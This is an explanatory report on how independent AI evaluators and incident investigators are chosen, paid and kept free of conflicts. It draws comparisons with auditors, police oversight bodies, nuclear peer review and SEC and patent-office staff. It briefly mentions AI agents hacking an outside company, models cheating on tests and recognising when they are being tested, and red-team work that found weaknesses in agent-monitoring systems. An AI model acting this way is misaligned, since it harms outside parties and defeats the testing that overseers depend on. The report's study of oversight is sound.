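# Independence and appointment rules for AI auditors and incident investigators

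## What independence means for an auditor or investigator

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, increasingly let outsiders examine their models, their safeguards and sometimes their accidents. Many of these outsiders used to work for the same companies or move in the same professional circle, and the company under examination usually picks them. Financial auditing, credit rating and accident investigation have used similar arrangements for longer, and people in those fields still argue over whether an examiner from the industry is lenient towards it, and over the remedy. Formal independence means legal or organisational separation from the party being examined, such as separate ownership, a statute or a declaration of no conflict. A formally independent examiner can still owe the job to the company under examination. An appointment rule settles who chooses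 the examiner, from what pool, for how long, and who can remove them.

An auditor is an outside person or body that checks a company's claims or practices against a standard and reports the result. AI has few auditors in this strict sense so far. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law, SB 315, requires developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028 and to publish summaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors deep access to non-public information and sorts audits into four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the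 highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

An evaluator tests AI models or a developer's safeguards, with or without a fixed standard. For example, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI agents inside those companies, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). An embedded evaluator does this work inside the company for a period, with almost as much access as an employee.

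Evaluators care about the difference between testing and auditing. METR, for example, says it did not audit GPT-4 or Claude in its early projects with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to report their findings outside the companies. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen tasks) and never saw the version that OpenAI released. Nobody had formally committed to considering the results when deciding whether to release the models.

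A ratings body grades companies or products on a common scale so that outsiders can compare them. Credit rating agencies do this for bonds. In AI, an expert panel has given developers letter grades for safety. Forkast reported that Anthropic, the overall leader, got a D+ for its controls against catastrophic risks, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

An incident investigator establishes what happened in a specific failure and why. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how its AI agents came to hack the company Hugging Face. METR has also proposed a more regular arrangement, in which independent researchers would lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and could run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident,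 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

### Who examines AI developers now

The field of third-party AI evaluation is small. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as the main groups and notes that most such groups are nonprofits. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested models since its founding in November 2023.

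Most of this work is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found no law in force that requires developers to submit to outside evaluation. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, said in an interview for Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that the companies "kind of write their own rules." Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT notes, but signing is optional. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but it has no legal force. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, writes that firms "may" engage outside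 assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results.

### Five questions inside one word

A company that calls its evaluator independent may mean any of several things, and a good answer to one of the questions below is only weak evidence of good answers to the others.

One concern about independence is the revolving door, the movement of staff in either direction between an overseeing body and the firms it oversees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, as TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts, and METR's critics and defenders disagree about how much such ties matter. In the other direction, Kahn reports that the few people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that former employees may still hold company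 shares that they cannot sell for some years. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which someone may not move between overseer and overseen, or may not work on a former employer's case.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses it. OpenAI says that it coordinated the external assessments of GPT-5 itself. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, and METR labels twelve of them partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, so METR didn't need an invitation. A company that chooses its own auditor can also shop around for a favourable one, and Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Random assignment goes further by allocating auditors to firms by lot, so that neither side chooses the other.

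Who pays an auditor and who chooses it are separate questions, although the same party often does both. In an issuer-pays arrangement, that party is the one being audited or rated. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but does accept free access to their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator can also have other business with the company it evaluates. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large firms, so a harsh finding by its evaluators could cost Accenture money even if the evaluation fee stayed the same.

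The fourth question is who sets the scope, access and publication terms. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the model Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. To its credit, SecureBio disclosed the shortfall, but it had to narrow the assessment.

Independence also depends on who can remove the examiner. A fixed term can protect an auditor who displeases a client, whereas a company can drop an evaluator who works by invitation by not inviting them again. The people an evaluator talks to can also come under pressure. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees for what the company called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside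 evaluators. OpenAI disputed that characterisation.

In practice, an auditor can meet one definition of independence and fall short of another. The UK AISI belongs to the state, and the companies do not employ its staff, so it does well on formal independence. But it tests unreleased models by arrangement with the developers, which leaves them considerable control over access. METR has more former insiders close to its work and no government behind it, yet it can publish on a downloadable model whenever it chooses.

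### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor reaches the judgement that the evidence supports, whatever the client would prefer. Independence in appearance depends on whether a reasonable and informed outsider who knew of the auditor's ties would think the auditor impartial. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats the two together when it credits third-party evaluators with removing "real or perceived conflicts or biases."

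Actual independence and the appearance of independence need separate treatment. Accenture's evaluators may well be scrupulous, and NPR's reporting contains no evidence that the firm's other contract has biased their judgement. But that contract still creates an appearance problem, which the two companies' press releases did not address. The reverse case is harder to spot. An evaluator with no financial tie to a company may soften a report out of friendship, or because he expects to apply for a job there next year.

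Independence rules mostly address the appearance of independence, because a regulator can check an examiner's shareholdings and employment history but not their state of mind. This is sensible, since public trust depends on appearance and ties that look bad sometimes are bad. But banning visible ties improves examinations only if those ties change what examiners find or report, and researchers have to study the results of examinations to learn whether they do.

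### Rigour as finding times reporting

Rigour is how likely an examination is to find a real fault and to report it. The idea comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, who in 1981 defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula:

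rigour = (chance of finding a fault) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

The chance of reporting covers only faults that the examiner has already found, so one can multiply it by the chance of finding a fault without assuming that the two are unrelated.

Suppose there are two examiners. The insider spent years in the industry, knows where to look for problems and finds 80% of them, but she has friends at the company and reports only 70% of what she finds. The outsider finds 50% of the problems and reports nearly all of those.

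| Examiner | Chance of finding | Chance of reporting once found | Share of all faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.80 | 0.70 | 56% |
| Outsider | 0.50 | 0.95 | 47.5% |
| Insider, more reluctant | 0.80 | 0.55 | 44% |

On the starting numbers, the insider is the better choice, even with her ties to former colleagues. The outsider becomes the better choice if the insider's chance of reporting falls from 0.70 to below about 0.59 (0.475 divided by 0.80), which is not a large drop. Without data, nobody can tell whether a former colleague's chance of reporting is just above or just below that point, and the insider's advantage in finding faults is just as uncertain. A person can consistently believe that insiders know more and that they keep quiet more often, but those beliefs alone don't settle whom to hire.

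The same arithmetic gives a reason to care about appointment rules. Suppose a different rule, such as assignment by lot with a fixed fee, raised the insider's chance of reporting a fault she finds to the outsider's 0.95. She would then report 76% of all faults, far more than either examiner in the table. Whether any real rule has an effect that large also has to be measured.

Two examiners with similar totals can also fail in different ways. Out of 100 faults, the insider in the first row misses 20 and keeps quiet about 24, while the outsider misses 50 and keeps quiet about two or three. At least one person knows about a suppressed fault, and there may be a file on it that a whistleblower or a court could uncover, but a missed fault may stay unknown until it does harm.

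An evaluator's chance of finding a fault depends on access as well as skill. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers who get days instead of weeks with a model and share a single connection with other testers, each with a usage cap. A company that sets such terms makes faults harder to find without pressuring anyone to be dishonest. The models also make testing harder, because they increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them.

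DeAngelo's formula does not penalise false alarms, so an examiner who declared every product faulty would score 100%. Any measure of rigour therefore also needs a check on whether the reported faults are real.

### How researchers measure rigour

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a company's books or its models, so researchers have to judge from partial evidence whether an audit report is true. The most direct method is the back-check, in which a second party repeats the measurement on a sample of the auditor's work. This works best when the thing being measured doesn't change between the two measurements. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so a back-check would require the company to preserve the version that the first team examined.

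Other methods rely on later events. Researchers who study credit ratings count how many highly rated bonds later default. Those who study auditing look for errors that surface in accounts an auditor had approved, or measure how long the errors took to surface. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) treats faster discovery as a sign of better auditing. For bodies that handle complaints against police officers or doctors, researchers often use the share of complaints that investigators uphold. That share rises when investigators are tougher, but also when the complaints are stronger.

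Penalties also provide evidence about auditor independence, but they are hard to interpret. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined 533 cases in which a company had misrepresented its accounts and found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the auditor who had signed off in 93 of them, or 17%. They do not judge whether that rate is too low or too high, because auditors were probably not complicit in every case. They also found that the SEC charged the largest audit firms significantly less often than smaller ones. Large firms may do better work, or the SEC may treat them more gently, and the raw rate does not distinguish between these explanations.

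Two reasonable measures of audit quality can give opposite impressions. The US board that inspects audit firms reported deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, a rate its chair called unacceptably high. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, instead measured how often auditors' opinions were correct, and judged their accuracy extraordinarily high. They estimated that the market value lost around the disclosure of serious errors was about 0.025% of the market's average value a year. Both findings can be true, because inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and a careless audit of accurate accounts still ends in a correct opinion. Accuracy figures can also be too high, because they count an opinion as correct if errors in the accounts were never discovered.

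The worst problems arise when companies choose who oversees them. For example, a strict auditor might find and report 80% of faults and a lenient one 40%. Careful companies, 10% of which have a fault, hire the strict auditor to show that they are well run. Companies with something to hide, 30% of which have a fault, prefer the lenient one. The strict auditor then reports 8 faults per 100 clients and the lenient auditor reports 12, so ranking them by reported faults makes the lenient auditor look better. Counting later failures instead exaggerates the strict auditor's advantage. The lenient auditor leaves 18 faults per 100 clients unreported and the strict auditor leaves 2, a ninefold difference, although the lenient auditor fails to report only three times as large a share of the faults.

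Statistical adjustment for company size or past conduct helps somewhat, but the data rarely show what a company knows it has to hide. The most persuasive studies therefore use cases in which someone other than the company decided who would oversee it, either by lot or through a rule change that affected many firms at once.

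## Investigators who come from the field they oversee

Research on an investigator's past job seldom meets the standard of random assignment, because careers aren't assigned at random. The case for hiring former insiders is that someone who has done the work knows which logs exist, who would have seen a warning, and when an engineer's explanation doesn't make sense. Barnes, METR's founder, made this case in a fundraising post, arguing that METR needs staff who follow the latest research closely because developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on training details. METR has to compete with the developers to hire these people.

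Loyalty and friendship can make investigators from the field less independent, mostly at the reporting stage, when a former employee may accept a private promise to fix a fault instead of reporting it. A cooling-off period removes much of this risk.

Shared assumptions are harder to deal with because they affect what an investigator counts as a fault. Someone who spent years releasing models after a week of safety testing may see a week as normal and never report it as a fault, even with no friends to protect. A cooling-off period won't help if the whole industry has the same habit. Insiders are therefore probably better than outsiders at spotting hidden breaches of the usual standard, but worse at noticing that the standard is too low.

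Former employees who have kept shares in a company have a financial conflict of interest even if they have no friends left there. A person with $1 million of stock loses $50,000 if a damning report cuts the company's value by 5%. Shares in a competitor create the opposite incentive, since a harsh report on one developer could help another. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Its former employees may soon find it easier to sell their shares, since the company has filed the registration document for a US share offering, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Until a former employee can sell, the simplest remedy is to keep her off that company's evaluations, since disclosing the conflict doesn't remove it.

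### Former police officers who investigate the police

Police complaints bodies have argued for decades about using former officers. Ontario created its Special Investigations Unit (SIU) in 1990 to investigate deaths and serious injuries involving the police, which police forces had previously done themselves. Provincial law barred former officers from running the unit and barred current officers from working as its investigators. Former officers could investigate, but not in cases involving a force they had belonged to. That rule addressed loyalty to old colleagues but not the habits that officers share across forces.

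Ontario's Ombudsman, André Marin, thought those habits were the problem. Marin had run the SIU himself in the 1990s, and his 2008 report, *Oversight Unseen*, described an organisation steeped in police culture. Much of his evidence concerned delays that investigators tolerated. Police forces notified the unit late, and officers were slow to hand in notes and sit for interviews, but the SIU rarely objected. Such delays give witnesses time to compare accounts. A former officer could easily see them as ordinary professional courtesy, even if an outsider might have treated them as obstruction.

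That reading is plausible, but Marin also blamed the unit's weak legal powers and a lack of support from the provincial government. Without the power to compel an interview, an investigator with no police background might have waited just as long.

Michael Tulloch, an Ontario appeal judge, also considered whether former officers should investigate police in his 2017 review of the province's police oversight bodies. He accepted that they bring investigative skills that are hard to find elsewhere, and he didn't recommend excluding them. He proposed mixed teams, with about half of the investigators coming from outside policing. On such a team, an outsider can ask why a practice is considered normal, and a former officer can judge whether the answer makes sense.

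England and Wales had a similar argument about former police officers investigating the police. The Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC) began work in 2004, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) replaced it in 2018. In 2013 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee complained that the IPCC relied too heavily on former officers and urged it to reduce them to a fifth of its investigators. The committee also thought the IPCC had too little money and too few powers, and objected that police forces still handled most complaints against their own officers. Today the law bars anyone with a police career from heading the IOPC, but it still allows them to work there as investigators.

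None of these reviews compared former officers with other investigators on similar cases, and no published study seems to have isolated the effect of a police background. The two groups may get different cases. If a manager gives the hardest shootings to former homicide detectives, those detectives may uphold fewer complaints because the evidence is less clear. An agency could avoid this problem at little cost by assigning lead investigators by rota for a year or two and then rechecking a sample of the files.

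*Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (2016), an often-cited study of police oversight by William Terrill and Jason Ingram, compared complaints in eight American cities. Departments upheld complaints more often in cities where civilians could review the department's own decision. This suggests that outside review matters, although the sample is small and the cities differ in many other ways. The study doesn't show whether a former officer on the reviewing body would have decided differently from a civilian.

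The reviewers in Ontario and London may still have been right to worry, because the appearance of independence matters. A bereaved family has good reason to doubt an inquiry led by a retired officer, and a complaints body that families distrust will hear from fewer witnesses. But the evidence from police oversight on whether former officers actually find or report less consists of informed impressions.

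### Why nuclear operators judge one another strictly

The American nuclear industry has relied on insiders more heavily than any police complaints body, with better results. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant an inspection team that includes staff borrowed from other utilities. Those who inspect a control room may run one themselves the rest of the time, and the people they inspect may later inspect them, which would seem to encourage leniency on both sides.

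Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why engineers who reviewed other utilities' nuclear plants mostly reviewed them fairly. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could close down the whole industry, so a visiting engineer who overlooked a fault put his own employer at risk. The utilities also had little to gain commercially from one another's poor ratings, because most held regional monopolies.

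INPO then attached consequences to its judgements. It grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and its president presented the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run utility had to sit among his peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so utilities pay more for insurance when their plants are graded poorly.

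The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised it for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the utility's directors condemning its management, and the top executives left. The insiders had reported the fault to the company, but the company acted only after a regulator used its power to close the plant. Rees thought the threat of NRC action was part of what made INPO effective.

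INPO keeps its plant evaluations and grades confidential, on the theory that operators speak more freely to colleagues who won't publish what they hear. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality may well have improved the inspections by encouraging candour, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO's grades were right. American plants became more reliable after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns, but the NRC was tightening its rules over the same years, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

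INPO's experience is strong evidence that people from an industry can be strict with it, but it depended on conditions that AI developers only partly share. A disaster at one AI company could bring harsh regulation on all of them, as nuclear executives feared would happen in their industry. But AI companies compete directly for customers and staff, no mutual insurer sets their premiums according to an inspector's grade, and no regulator with the power to shut down a model backs their evaluators.

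Many bank supervisors once worked for banks, which should make finance a better source of statistics, but economists have mostly studied where supervisors work after they leave. Christopher Adolph studied earlier careers in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) and found that central bankers who had worked in private finance tended to prefer tighter policy and lower inflation. Past careers are therefore associated with different decisions, but setting interest rates is very different from catching a bank in a breach, and governments choose central bankers partly for the views they already hold.

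### The dispute over METR

Barnes and Brundage both came from OpenAI, which is not unusual in the field. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AISI, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as Barnes did. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI.

These connections became a public controversy in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators. Two days later, the Substack author Kevin Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation in a post on X. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, invested early in Anthropic and put the shares into his charitable foundation, Good Ventures. Bass claims that Good Ventures is the main source of money for a network that includes METR, and that METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's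 payroll," he wrote. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* that Bass's post had nearly five million views, and said it had not evaluated whether the post's claims were true. The table shows that some of them are. Coefficient Giving, which appears in the table, is a grant-making organisation that advises on much of Moskovitz's giving and is legally separate from Good Ventures.

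| Alleged link | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| METR employs people from AI companies | True. Barnes is one, and METR's staff also includes former Anthropic employees, according to the Argentine outlet El Destape. |
| Anthropic and METR's supposed funders have a family tie | True of Anthropic and Coefficient Giving. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic. |
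| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | True. Moskovitz says that all of his Anthropic shares are in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. |
| The foundation pays for METR | Not shown. METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete. |
| Anthropic pays METR | METR denies it. It does accept free use of Anthropic's models. |

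METR said it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR also states on its website that it can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier position. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. AVERI does take donations from AI company employees, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage calls these donors "people who know where the bodies are buried" and presents their donations as a sign of unease inside the companies.

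METR's answer refutes the payroll claim, but it doesn't rule out donors who own Anthropic shares, since a shareholder is not an AI company and may not be an executive of one. METR also thanks pooled funds, which combine money from many donors, without listing who paid into them. A better-documented link than the one Bass chose is through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR acknowledges support that the fund recommended, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021.

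Such a link would probably matter little. Bass's figure of more than $7.7 billion for the foundation's stake matches the top of a Forbes estimate, which put it at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. If a damning METR report knocked 5% off Anthropic's value, which would be an enormous reaction, a 0.8% stake would lose about $390 million. That is around 4% of the $10.1 billion in assets that Good Ventures reported in its latest available tax filing, though this is a rough guide because the filing and the valuation come from different dates. The foundation could easily keep funding METR after such a loss, even if it paid for everything METR does. The loss would hurt a METR researcher far less than the damage to their reputation if a cover-up came to light.

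The donors' influence over which organisations exist is a more serious concern. A foundation doesn't need to pressure an evaluator over a particular report if it can decide which evaluators grow large enough for a company to invite. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which an evaluator with a different outlook and no connections to philanthropists would struggle to match.

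The family tie is similarly weak evidence. Neither Daniela Amodei nor Karnofsky works at METR. The closest documented contact is that Karnofsky co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR then reviewed. A METR reviewer who knew him socially, or hoped for a grant from the organisation he founded, might have found it awkward to be harsh, but nobody has shown that either was true of any reviewer.

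### A shared outlook

Bass also called the people in these organisations an "ideological monoculture." Campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence are unlikely allies of his, but they make a similar criticism. They argue that evaluators have absorbed the companies' assumption that development may continue until somebody proves a particular model dangerous, and that companies should instead have to prove it safe. They add that evaluators who share friends and career paths with developers will tend to look for the failures that developers already worry about.

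Bass thinks that evaluators exaggerate the danger of AI because fear brings in money and regulation, while the campaigners think that evaluators make the danger look manageable. Bass's claim is especially difficult to test because he also believes that METR must protect Anthropic, so he could take a mild report as evidence of the financial motive and an alarming one as evidence of the ideological motive.

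Defenders of evaluators reply that expertise is scarce, that financial regulators have always hired from Wall Street, and that critics should point to bad decisions rather than acquaintances. This is a good answer to insinuations about individuals, but it works less well against the worry about shared assumptions, which applies even if everyone in the field is honest. If ten evaluators learned the subject in the same few places, their ten favourable reports are much less reassuring than ten independent opinions would be. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

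Current proposals barely address investigators who come from the field they oversee. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September 2026 calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent." The minimum conditions that The Straits Times quoted bar evaluators from being owned or governed by AI companies, doing other significant business with them, or receiving payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator staffed entirely by former Anthropic employees could meet all of those conditions.

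### Whether METR's findings look weaker

METR's reviews of Anthropic contain real criticism, despite ties between the two organizations that could have softened it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of that review, each with an appendix on the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report in the ways the update anticipated.

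METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November, was milder than the previous round. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company would not want that finding made public, especially while preparing to sell shares.

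A sceptic could answer that METR criticises Anthropic's reasoning but still accepts its conclusion that the risk is low, as a captured reviewer would. An honest reviewer would do the same if the risk really was low and Anthropic had argued for it badly, and readers can't tell from the reviews alone which kind of reviewer METR is.

Comparing METR's work at different companies gives weak evidence about whether its ties bias it. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reported on three weeks of the same kind of work at OpenAI and also found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Barnes used to work for OpenAI and the disputed donors own part of Anthropic, so loyalty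 should have helped OpenAI and money should have helped Anthropic, yet METR reported problems at both. The two companies' systems may differ in quality, however, so similar results don't prove that METR tried equally hard at both.

Company vetoes can also leave gaps in the published record, whatever the reviewers' backgrounds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks before publication. That is reassuring about this review, but wherever a company holds a veto, readers may see only the reviews it was willing to have published.

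Nothing public shows that METR's background or donors have weakened a finding, and the critical reviews count somewhat against the charge. But those reviews can't rule out a fault that METR's staff failed to recognise because they think like Anthropic's staff. A back-check by a second team could test for that. Its members would be competent but would never have worked for an AI company or moved in its circle. They would get the same documents and access as METR and write their own review before seeing METR's. If they kept finding serious problems that METR had missed or played down, the critics would have the evidence they now lack. Such a team would be hard to find, because people who know enough to do the work have usually learned it at AI companies or from people in their circle.

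## Investigators who may later work for the field

An evaluator who has never worked for an AI company may still hope to join one. Koivula and Tlaie count this as a risk to independence and compare it to regulators moving to firms they once oversaw. Researchers have better evidence on the influence of future jobs than of past ones, because they can look up where overseers later worked and check how those overseers had treated their future employers.

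### Two predictions about ambition

Suppose an official would earn $1 million more over her career by taking a job at a firm she regulates than by staying in her current job. If going easy on the firm raises her chance of an offer by five percentage points, leniency is worth $50,000 to her in expected earnings. But the firm may want someone competent, and a weak investigation could make her look careless. If leniency lowers her chance by five points, she loses the same amount. The prospect of an industry job can therefore make an official more lenient or stricter, depending on what employers want from her.

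deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call the lenient version "rent seeking" and the strict version the "human capital" hypothesis. The strict version goes back to two economists writing in 1995. Yeon-Koo Che argued that officials who expect firms to pay for expertise will build it up by enforcing the rules thoroughly, and David Salant argued that strict enforcement can signal competence to employers.

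The two hypotheses predict different patterns. If officials trade leniency for jobs, they should treat the firm that later hires them better than other firms, and the gap should widen when firms are hiring. If officials compete on skill, those who leave for private jobs should have been tougher or more accurate than those who stayed, especially when the new employer needs that skill.

### Lawyers at the SEC

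deHaan and colleagues tested both ideas on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data collection, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms, which may defend companies against the SEC. Another 11% had gone to other employers and the rest had stayed. Counting wins would have said little, because 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can be tough or lenient. The researchers instead recorded the damages, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

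In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who later joined law firms obtained more than the others did, but they did not differ on criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The result was clearer when the study compared the firms they joined. It measured how much each firm specialised in defending clients against the SEC by counting the firm's cases in the sample. Compared with lawyers who joined a middle-ranked firm, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had obtained 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The specialist firms had the most to gain from a friendly official, but they hired the lawyers who had been toughest.

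Talent could explain part of this, since the best lawyers may both win more and get better offers. The result held when deHaan and colleagues adjusted for experience and an Ivy League law degree. They also point out that if talent explained everything, all the lawyers who left should look tough, but only those who joined specialist firms did. Specialist firms may simply be best at spotting good SEC lawyers, though, so this doesn't quite settle the question. If ambition makes lawyers work harder, banning them from private jobs would weaken enforcement. If the firms only pick out people who were already good, a ban would do less to reduce the effort of those who stay.

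The study also found some signs of rent seeking. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who later joined specialist firms if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firms had many former SEC staff. Contacts probably matter more in those settings.

A more serious gap is that the sample contains only cases the SEC chose to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could drop an inquiry early, and the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. The researchers tested for this indirectly, reasoning that a lawyer can't easily drop a case that the press is following, so leniency in such cases should show up in milder charges. They found no such pattern. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, was still unconvinced. He told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt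 Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before any case reached litigation.

The job someone took is also an imperfect measure of the job they wanted. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, examined how the study measured both career incentives and oversight. A lawyer who spent years going easy on law firms and never got an offer counts as someone who stayed. Enough of these lawyers would make those who stayed look lenient and those who left look strict by comparison, even if ambition made everyone more lenient. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff who leave for private practice inconclusive. That seems right for the most important decisions, which are made before a case exists.

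### Patent examiners

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found clear favouritism at the US patent office. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, usually while corresponding with the law firm that filed the inventor's application. Many examiners later join such firms for better pay. Within each technical specialty, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones from firms they like.

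The researchers studied just over a million patent applications that the office decided between 2001 and 2015. Since each examiner handles applications from many firms, they could compare an examiner's decisions on the firm that later hired her with her decisions on other firms. Examiners' approval rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers, depending on the statistical adjustments. An examiner who approved 67 out of 100 applications from other firms would approve roughly 75 to 79 out of 100 from her future employer.

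Innocent explanations are possible. An examiner might see good applications from a firm, approve them, and later want to work there because she admires its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests that make this unlikely:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, by about five percentage points in the most demanding version of the analysis. They never joined those firms, but might have.
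- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and it shrank during recessions.
- Examiners tend to find jobs near their old universities. Those who later left the office granted more patents to firms near their university, while those who stayed did not. They had chosen their universities before they saw any applications.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. If those firms had simply filed better applications, one would expect more citations.

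Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding, or a habit of being courteous to possible employers, would produce the same evidence as a corrupt deal.

### Rating analysts and bank supervisors

Credit-rating analysts sometimes leave to join companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before leaving, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they covered. The fees that companies usually pay for their ratings can't explain why an analyst favoured only the company that later hired her, because those fees put pressure on the whole agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings.

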